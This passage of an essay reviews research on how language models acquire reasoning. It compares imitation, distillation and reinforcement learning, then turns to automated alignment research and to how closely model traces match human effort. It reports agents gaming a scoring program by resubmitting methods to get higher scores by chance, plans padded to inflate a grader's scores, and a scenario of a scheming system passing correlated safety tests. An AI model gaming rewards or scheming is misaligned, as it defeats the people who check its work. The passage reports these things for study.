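| Final R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

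Guo and colleagues compare the 59.0% with R1-Zero's score and blame the gap on the small seed set. Relative to the base model, though, imitating a few thousand good traces seems to have produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero got from 5.3 million of its own attempts. Imitation is a very efficient way to learn to reason once the right text exists, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to get that text.

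Distillation into smaller models gave a similar result. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained to imitate R1's examples instead. The 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much text as MIRI had hoped to buy.

In his essay *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei, whose 2022 paper introduced chain-of-thought prompting, argues that a model should imitate people only until it sometimes succeeds. After that, he writes, it should learn only from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a person's and imitation doesn't make use of them. He considers it well accepted that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve mathematical word problems better than imitating human-written reasoning does.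 Most of the essay applies the idea to his own career, in which he found that he could not surpass successful colleagues by copying methods that depended on strengths he lacked.

Wei's argument applies to Christiano's block-stacking robot, since rewarding it for a standing pile would have taught it to take the ten seconds it needed. But both arguments assume that someone can tell whether the pile is standing.

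### Fifty problems solved by people and by a model

DeepSeek's preprint reports that models trained on good model-written traces consistently outperform models trained directly on human-generated data. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training data more directly in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. A typical one asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². They collected solutions from people and from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to imitate one set or the other.

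QwQ wrote 512 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one that was correct and about 3,000 tokens long. The human authors were volunteers who had once competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. The researchers told them to describe their thinking in great detail and not to copy the style of reasoning models. They then revised the human solutions three times:

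- The second version had labelled phases, including "But wait..." for a mistake or obstacle and "Let's try another approach" for what came next.
- The third version added a section on special cases and simpler forms of the problem, as a teacher might suggest to a student.
- The fourth version put the steps in the order in which someone might have discovered them, because the volunteers had tended to state a conclusion before the steps that led to it.

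The test had 256 problems from two American competitions in 2024 and 2025. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The table gives the share of attempts that were correct, and the share of problems for which the most common of the 64 answers was correct.

| What Qwen2.5-32B imitated | Examples | Single attempts | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| QwQ traces with wrong final answers | 50 | 21.21% | 33.59% |
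| QwQ traces without phrases such as "but wait" | 50 | 18.70% | 33.20% |
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Solutions by a related model without long reasoning | 2,499 | 12.26% | 14.84% |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model that specialises in mathematics but doesn't write long reasoning, scored 11.72% on single attempts and 16.14% with its most common answer. The base model beat it after training on just 20 QwQ traces, scoring 17.10% and 27.73%. Training on human solutions seems to have added little or nothing. When the researchers put 20 QwQ traces in the base model's prompt without training it on them, it scored 5.38% and 13.28%, about the same as the models trained on human solutions.

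In the second row, all 50 traces ended in a wrong answer, and the student learned just as much from them. Du and colleagues suggest that such traces still contain many sound intermediate steps. In the third row, the researchers deleted the ten most common phrases associated with reflection, again with little effect. Similarly, adding "But wait..." to the human solutions did not help. The results also changed little with the difficulty of the problems, or with whether the 50 traces covered 50 problems or only 10. Longer traces helped somewhat. When the traces averaged about 8,000 tokens, the student's most common answer was right 37.11% of the time.

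Fifty traces with wrong answers can't have taught the student model much mathematics. More likely, they showed it how to keep going, test guesses and abandon bad ones, which let it use abilities it already had. Smaller models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were trained on the same traces and did no better than the non-reasoning benchmark, perhaps because they had less ability to draw on.

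### Why the human solutions taught so little

These results look bad for human records, but the experiment differs in several ways from the proposal to record researchers.

The human and QwQ training sets each had only fifty examples. That is clearly enough when the examples all have the same style and structure, but it may be too few when several people wrote them, each in their own way. Du and colleagues suspect that the mixture of styles made the human solutions harder to learn from. Length is a less likely explanation, because training on QwQ traces averaging about 2,400 tokens, shorter than any version of the human solutions, still gave 19.67% on single attempts.

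QwQ also had the advantage of belonging to the same model family as its student, which would already have assigned fairly high probability to much of QwQ's wording. Human wording is less predictable, so the student has to learn the author's style as well as the mathematics. The student trained on its 50 examples 50 times, which may have disrupted its existing behavior more than it improved its reasoning.

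The other results partly support this explanation. Training on plain solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, another member of the family, gave about 12% on single attempts, well above the human solutions. When that model edited the fourth human version, the score rose from 4.47% to 7.82% or 10.03%, depending on the instructions. So familiar wording may account for much of the difference between 4% and 12%. It doesn't explain the further rise to 19% with QwQ's traces, because both teachers are related to the student. When the student was scored on its most common answer, human solutions and plain model solutions gave fairly close results, and only QwQ's traces did much better. The human text apparently made the student less consistent, while QwQ's traces taught it something that neither of the others did.

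A model can learn to reason from a teacher outside its own model family. Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, reached 50.4% on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from R1. But we can't infer from the volunteers' 50 solutions how well a model would do after training on 800,000 human examples.

The most serious problem is that the volunteers did not write process records. Du and colleagues say that people usually solve a problem informally before composing a solution, so the written steps are a reconstruction. Their fourth version rearranged those steps into a plausible order of discovery, but it was still a reconstruction. MIRI's rule against explanations written afterwards would have excluded all four versions. The human set also contained no incorrect solutions, and adding "But wait..." to a solution one already knows is not much like discovering a mistake.

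The experiment does show that long, careful explanations by experts can be poor training text, even when the experts are trying to reveal how they think, and that editing the explanations to read like live reasoning doesn't fix them. To test real process records, researchers would record people talking as they solve problems for the first time, and leave in all the dead ends. They would recruit a few people, give each of them many problems, and compare the records with reasoning from a model unrelated to the student. Du and colleagues released all four versions of their data and remain optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could work even in small amounts.

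### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If 20 traces can turn a base model into a reasoning model, the base model must already have had most of the abilities it needed. That would also explain how R1-Zero could learn without examples to imitate, since outcome reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already sometimes produces.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting each base model try a problem k times and counting the problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem this way with probability 1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

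Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves thirty times as many problems on average. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first but has no chance of solving the second.

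Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training continued, a model's average score rose while the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

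With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true for 5 out of 6 problems, leaving aside one unclear case. The trained models did about as well, with 23 out of 25 and 4 out of 6. The AIME numbers are small, but they suggest that the base models were doing more than guessing.

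They also compared this with distillation and found that distillation can teach a model new patterns of reasoning and let it solve problems that its base model can't. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking inside the models. Its researchers identified kinds of reasoning step in the models' internal activity. They then had a base model write the text and used a reasoning model to choose which kind of step came next. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, and that distillation adds new ones.

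If this is right, process records could still improve a model's competence in ways that rewards cannot. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an expert's way of thinking if the base model lacks it, but the model can learn it by imitating the expert's text. Du and colleagues' results suggest that human text may work less well for this than a reasoning model's traces.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can extend what a base model can do. In a 2025 paper known as ProRL, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained models for longer and on less familiar tasks. They reported that the trained models solved some problems that the base models could not, no matter how many times they tried, and concluded that reinforcement learning can discover new ways to solve problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that models can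 go beyond their base, with the help of a training curriculum.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is not convinced by ProRL. If a problem has 20 steps and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the figure for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 36% of the time. An experimenter would see what looks like a new ability, although the base model already got each step right fairly often.

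Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A model that can solve a problem is more useful than one that can't, regardless of how it learned the separate steps. But Byrnes's distinction is the right one for deciding whether to collect process records. If the model can already take each step, a reward can teach it to combine them, provided training starts with problems short enough that it sometimes succeeds. Someone has to demonstrate a step only if the model would otherwise never take it.

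### How much of the competence comes from imitation

Byrnes argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning both training on general text and any later training on demonstrations. He claims that reinforcement learning contributes little compared with what the model has already learned by that stage, though he does not deny that it matters a great deal in practice.

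One of his arguments counts "bits of selection". Each halving of the odds against success is one bit. In his made-up example, a model that produces text at random has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of completing some task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%:

imitation: log₂ (10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂ (0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

Reinforcement learning turns a useless model into a useful one, but supplies only about 3% of the bits. That share depends on the task, and in the example with 20 steps, reinforcement learning would supply about 65 bits. Byrnes replies that in such cases a long answer is also much harder to produce at random, so imitation still supplies far more.

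The arithmetic is correct, but most of the 322 bits are needed to write grammatical sentences on the right subject. The calculation shows that imitation is necessary, which few people doubt, but it provides very little evidence about where the model learned to choose a good experiment or distrust a good result.

Byrnes also points out that a reward carries little information. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the trace, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million traces gave it at most about 5.3 million bits. If its base model had learned only a hundredth of a bit from each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, it would still have learned about 28,000 times as much. Byrnes's own rough estimate is that reinforcement learning could use half the computing power in training but provide only 0.01% of the information.

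Readers objected that a few bits can matter greatly. One of them observed that a language model knows which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, and that this takes up information but has no bearing on how well it reasons. General methods can be very compact. The same reader could write a working reinforcement learning program in about 500 lines of code. If good reasoning depends on a few such general methods, a small amount of information in the right place could change a model's abilities a lot. (The reader was more concerned with the model's goals, to which the same point applies.)

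Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their computing power on reinforcement learning if models learned so little from it. Byrnes answered that companies badly want the small change it makes. The only way to get that change with less computing power is to distill a model that already reasons well, and that can't produce a model better than any that exists. A third reader added that training on general text has diminishing returns, so at the present scale a little reinforcement learning may help as much as training on a lot more text.

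Reinforcement learning can build knowledge on a large scale in some settings. Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of about 72 hours. He thinks nothing comparable has happened with language models. When a model produces a new mathematical result and its reasoning is available, mathematicians who know the field can usually follow it quickly using ideas they already have. A reader replied that Go has properties few other fields share, so it is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning will do elsewhere.

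The experiments Byrnes relies on all used open models that are well behind the best systems of 2026, and he warns against leaning on them too much. Besides Yue and colleagues' study, he cites two papers in which base models without reinforcement learning came close to reasoning models. One used a cleverer sampling method, and the other made random changes to the model's parameters and took a majority vote. One reader guessed that the picture was accurate for early reasoning models and explains less and less about newer ones. The most useful new evidence would come from repeating the many-attempt test on the base model behind a current leading system.

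Byrnes also believes that the companies still pay for demonstrations, especially records of experts' reasoning, years after reinforcement learning became standard. If so, they don't regard reinforcement learning as a complete substitute for human reasoning. The evidence is thin, because the estimate he cites, that each company spends $10 to $15 billion a year on data, includes the tasks and checkers for reinforcement learning, and he couldn't separate that spending from spending on demonstrations.

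A reader described another way experts' thinking may get into the models. A person corrects a model and gives it hints as it works on a problem until it succeeds, and the company then trains the model on the transcript with the hints removed. The transcript is partly a record of human judgment, although the model wrote most of it. The reader guessed that companies have used something like 100,000 people at graduate-student level for various kinds of feedback, including this one.

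Developers may not need new process records for checkable tasks even if Byrnes is right about the share of imitation. He mostly means imitation of existing text, including many forum discussions and worked problems that people wrote for one another. R1-Zero started from a model trained on such text and learned to reason using a checker. As one of Byrnes's readers noted, writing a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem takes much less human work than writing out every step of a solution. That advantage disappears when nobody can write the checker. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human annotators to help create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

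## Research tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically

A program can mark a competition answer, but nobody can write one that decides whether a research question was worth asking. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though people can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The serious difficulty is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they argue that alignment research involves many of them.

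### What a reward could be at each stage of research

Most projects contain some tasks whose results can be checked automatically and some whose results cannot. The invented notebook about true and false statements shows where a developer could find a reward and what a model would learn from it.

The researcher wanted to know whether a model can tell when it is bluffing, but settled for the true/false question because it had labels. A developer could train a model to choose research questions by rewarding it for the citations its papers receive or for the approval of senior researchers. Citations take years and follow fashion, while approval favours questions that sound important. Either reward would probably favour the true/false question, because it leads more reliably to a finished paper.

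*Forming a hypothesis.* Training could reward a model for correctly predicting the results of experiments that people have already run. But safe predictions earn this reward most easily, and a good hypothesis is often one that most people doubted. The reward also trains the model only to predict results, not to explain them. A prediction of 98% for the last layer would have earned full marks even if the model had not identified that the probe was counting words.

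*Designing and running a test.* Automatic checks work best for this task. A program can confirm that code runs, that a second run gives the same numbers, or that a benchmark score went up. But a reward for accuracy would have favoured the leaky probe, which scored 98%, over the one without the leak, which scored 81%. It would therefore have discouraged the suspicion that made this good research. The developer could instead score the probe on statements of equal length, but only after somebody had noticed the leak.

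*Judging what the result shows.* The best reward is whether the conclusion survives a later experiment. If no one can run one, the developer has to rely on approval from people or another model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training for approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. One of their examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

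A developer could reward whole projects instead of dividing the work, but this would be very expensive. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 5.3 million attempts at problems. At $3,000 per attempt, the model budget in one of the 2026 experiments described below, that many research projects would cost about $16 billion, not counting the cost of paying experts to read the papers. A more capable model would need fewer attempts, but each attempt would still produce only one verdict for several days' work.

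Scoring a conclusion drawn from many results is harder still. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Each favourable result was certain if the system is honest and had a one-in-three chance if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they favour honesty by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If all ten papers would look favourable whenever the theory is wrong, together they favour honesty by only about ten to one. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of error especially dangerous because each paper, taken alone, could be correct. Developers also cannot safely learn from such mistakes by releasing the system to see what it does.

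### Judging the work or the way it was done

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods and what he calls conceptual research, which is closer to philosophy or to forecasting the future. He defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, not by the thinking it takes. He therefore excludes relativity, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. By the same definition, lowering a model's score on a deception benchmark is experimental work, while deciding whether the benchmark measures the kind of deception people worry about is largely conceptual.

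Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For a paper written by an AI, the first might mean reading it and rerunning its experiments, while the second would mean asking how the AI was created and how it did the work. In practice people do both, but they have to rely more on evaluating the process as the output gets harder to check. For conceptual research, often the only way left to check the output is for people to think about it, which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak.

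Process records would matter most as grounds for trust in these tasks, since readers can't easily tell whether the argument itself is sound. An earlier post, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, made a related case about theoretical research, long-range forecasting and policy decisions. It argued that systems trained on their process would have less opportunity to game a measure of results, and that outcome-based systems would be hard to replace once established.

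Carlsmith's own proposal doesn't depend on human records. In a talk on automating alignment, he suggests first automating research that has good empirical feedback, then using the automated researchers to improve how other research is evaluated. For instance, they could run many experiments on how training generalises or how to detect scheming. The plan is sensible but incomplete, because checking a model's output does not reveal what the model failed to think of. A reviewer could confirm every number in the notebook without noticing that nobody had returned to the question about bluffing.

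### Turning an expert forum into an exam

Some researchers have tried to construct rewards for tasks that lack them. Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, used a public mailing list of about 4,000 threads where biologists had discussed CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, for over a decade. The threads are closer to process records than papers are, because people wrote in about experiments that had gone wrong and proposed explanations before anyone knew the answer.

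The researchers turned the threads into training data as follows:

1. A language model read each thread and extracted a question, an expert's answer and the context.
2. A language model invented plausible wrong answers, which made the question multiple choice.
3. After removing duplicates and poor questions, the researchers had 3,332, of which they used 2,671 for training and the rest for testing.
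4. During reinforcement learning, a model earned two points for choosing the expert's answer and one for setting out an explanation and an answer in the required format.

Training improved the accuracy of small open models by more than 15% and worked better than imitation learning on the same material. The best system scored 81% on the test questions, using a fifth model to choose which of four trained models should answer.

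Yin and colleagues also gave 35 of the harder questions to three experts, who could not look anything up. They had an hour, which left less than two minutes to answer each question and justify the answer in writing. Together the experts gave 77 correct answers out of 105 (73.3%), and the best system gave 71 over three runs (67.6%), so the gap is small and uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 got 69 right, which suggests that the forum added little that a strong general model lacked.

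The reward did not depend on the content of the explanation. An expert who read the system's explanations found that some correct answers had partly or completely wrong reasoning behind them. In one case, the system chose the option that a process would become less frequent, but its explanation was that the process would stop altogether.

The conversion also made the task easier. A biologist on the mailing list had to think of "off-target effects" as the cause of a puzzling result, whereas the model only had to pick it from a list. The option counted as correct was the expert's reply, whether or not an experiment later confirmed it. The study therefore shows that people can extract a checkable task from a record of discussion, but doing so discards most of the discussion.

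### Marking research plans against a rubric

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an open-ended task, writing a research plan for a stated goal, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. Another model graded each plan against a rubric, a list of things a good plan should contain.

From each finished paper, a language model wrote a goal, a reference plan and a rubric, which was a list of requirements that a second model cut to ten. A frozen copy of the model in training graded the plans, and only the grader was given the rubric. It counted a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the fraction of requirements met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words. Having the rubric makes grading easier than planning, so a copy of the model can usefully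 grade the model's plans.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,872 machine learning goals. They then asked 25 experts to compare its plans with the original model's on 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They judged 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan.

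That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve work that has no single right answer, but the reward missed some flaws in the plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plans for soundness and for meeting the requirements, but judged the original model's plans more feasible in about 64% of comparisons. After roughly 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, while scores from a stronger outside model stopped improving in some respects. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

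Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could judge only how promising they looked. The rubrics were also drawn from finished papers, so they may favor the methods those papers used. One sample goal is to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools, and one of its ten requirements is that the plan use trial and error. That was presumably the original researchers' approach, but a plan without it might have been just as good. The model learns to propose what successful papers did, which is useful, but less so for a question that needs a new approach.

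Imitation made a smaller model worse in this study. The model met 12.0% of the requirements before training, 3.4% after imitating the reference plans and as much as 29.7% after reinforcement learning. But a language model had written the reference plans from finished papers, and the researchers found them vague. Like the volunteers' solutions in the mathematics experiment, they are a poor substitute for process records. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a model would learn from a researcher's successive drafts of a plan, including the ones a supervisor rejected.

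The 29.7% came from training without a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. With the penalty, the model met 23.3%. The starting model isn't a careful researcher, so this comparison didn't test the imitation bound, but it shows that requiring a model to stay close to something can considerably lower its measured performance.

### Automated research with a score

By 2026, developers could test whole automated researchers, and the results depended heavily on whether the task had a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the study of ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, used tasks that had a score. For each failure, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed training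 methods and tried them on a small model. A separate program returned a score that combined three to five benchmarks, and rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The best methods improved on the untrained model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

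This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 5 points too high. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

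Human guidance did not help the agents, which is the result most relevant to process records. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such tasks. But all the agents had read the published literature and relied on it heavily. 98% of their methods for the problem of giving in to users' beliefs were variations on one approach that built on a published paper. The agents already had human ideas from finished papers, so one more from a person may have added little.

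People had also done the fuzzy work in advance by deciding which failures mattered, building benchmarks for them and writing the rules against cheating. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They also note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

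### Automated research without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two finished papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has changed enough to make a model unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on its question, graded the results.

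The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' opening hypotheses were similar to those the authors had started with, so a shortage of ideas was not the main problem at the beginning. But the agents dropped promising hypotheses that failed a first small experiment on artificial or hand-picked data, then moved on to less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build was impossible.

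The agents also had good criticism available. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that can reliably recognise good research could provide the reward for training a model to produce it. They add that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer can tell good research from bad or rejects everything.

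Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers. Some team members disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software, produced most of the same failures, though that agent found more realistic data. The researchers plan further tests with stronger models.

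OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more favourable, but all its figures are the company's own. OpenAI reports that it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 standard working days for each day of human work in its research organisation. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

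OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier, and only on tasks whose outcomes could be determined, so the success rates are least informative about the fuzzy tasks. The company also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share may understate the importance of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. The interventions are better evidence, since they show that people still supplied something the agents lacked, but OpenAI doesn't report how many corrected the agents' judgement and how many supplied missing passwords.

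### Will skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers may not need to find a reward for every part of research. Training models on more and more checkable tasks may teach them general habits of good thinking that also work on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a version of this hope to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and are sceptical of it. For example, models write well, but this skill may come from human feedback on writing, which people can judge fairly reliably, and not from practice at mathematics.

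The rubric study offers some support for transfer. A model trained only on medical research goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, relative to its starting score. But both tasks involved planning, and language models graded both. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is closer to testing the transfer that matters, from engineering to research judgement, and there the agents' judgement lagged behind their engineering. However, it tested two models in mid-2026 and doesn't show whether the gap was closing. The agents wrote worse papers in trial runs without extended reasoning, so better reasoning does seem to help somewhat.

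A more basic problem is that developers can't measure transfer to a task they can't evaluate. If a model learns to predict the results of honesty tests, someone still has to decide whether it has learned what makes models honest or only how the tests behave. Bowkis and colleagues think this could be solved by either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when transfer occurs or better methods for judging the difficult task itself. Until developers have one of these, a rising score on checkable tasks is only weak evidence that a model is getting better at conceptual research.

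### Must research judgement come from people?

The failures in the two case studies occurred in just the parts of research that finished papers leave out. A model trained on many researchers' notebooks might learn judgement, such as when to give a weak idea a second chance and when to throw away a month's work. But the failures do not establish that models have to learn this judgement from human researchers.

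However, the agents' difficulties may have had other causes. They lost track of instructions over several days, and both Claude agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models misjudge time because they learned from human text but work at a very different speed. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If so, records of people at work could make the problem worse by teaching the model that an afternoon is enough for only one or two experiments.

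Human judgement is not a safe standard either. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed without good evidence in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light. A model trained on their notebooks would have learned the same error. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on the same correction, since one overconfident judgement could lead to the release of a dangerous system. A model that imitated human researchers would at least make mistakes of a kind that human reviewers are used to looking for.

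Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents can manage without much human judgement during the search when a score exists. Nobody has shown this for tasks without a score. The case for learning judgement from people is therefore plausible, but it is untested because none of these studies trained a model on real process records.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help, though they intend it to measure agents, not to train them. Researchers would collect the intermediate documents, meeting notes and code from a completed project, give an agent the material up to some point, and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do. The same test could compare an agent trained on other projects' records with one trained only by reinforcement. The project would need to be recent enough that its results were not in either agent's training data.

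## How closely reinforcement-learned traces resemble human reasoning

A model could learn good research judgement by reinforcement and still work in a way no researcher would. That would be enough for someone who wanted only competence, but premise 3 of the safety argument requires the steps of the work to stay close to a person's. A reward for final answers does nothing to ensure this, so any resemblance has to come from the human text the base model learned from, or from the problems themselves, which may lead very different solvers to similar steps.

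A trace can resemble human reasoning in at least three ways:

- **Wording.** The trace reads like a person thinking aloud.
- **Organisation.** The model divides its work among understanding the problem, exploring, carrying out a plan and checking, much as a person would.
- **Effort.** The model writes more on the problems that take people longer.

A model can resemble human reasoning in one of these ways without the others. It might write "far too good, so something was leaking", like the researcher in the invented notebook, and then not check anything. Another model might check all its work, but in a mixture of English and Chinese. Either could spend the longest on the problems people find easiest.

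### Which problems take more thought

The best-known evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the effort people and DeepSeek-R1 needed to solve problems. The seven types of problem ranged from simple arithmetic to puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. As MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted the model's tokens, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware.

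Problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) measures this with correlations, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, so trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human times. Between the averages for the seven types, it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, ranging from easy sums to grid puzzles. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that de Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five more open models, and extends the comparison to reasoning toward the best explanation.

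Hu and Wang compared the length of reasoning traces from two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with human response times on six of the task types. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. When they compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as those with two numbers and those with three, the harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. Having to carry a digit reliably slowed people down when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model's traces followed the same pattern.

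Hu and Wang tested whether the resemblance depends on how hard the model is told to think. But changing the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces on several tasks, so the steady correlations across settings are weak evidence either way.

Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, whether a person or a model does it. Hu and Wang summarise related points made by critics of de Varda's study. Dujmović compares a bird with a car to argue that two systems can perform similarly but work differently. Vankov and colleagues found long traces even for "2 + 2". De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in how much effort problems demand, not claiming that people and models use the same procedure. On that reading, the finding is interesting for psychology but provides little evidence about premise 3, which concerns the procedure.

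Reinforcement learning may not even be the main cause. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared 14 models with human response times on the same six tasks. (Yueqing Hu led both studies.) The average correlations within tasks were:

| Models | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model | 0.56 |
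| Six smaller chat models, asked to think step by step | 0.53 |
| The same six after distillation from R1 | 0.34 |

Ordinary chat models already show most of the resemblance to human reasoning. R1 has a modest advantage over them, but it is the only model in the comparison that learned its long reasoning by reinforcement.

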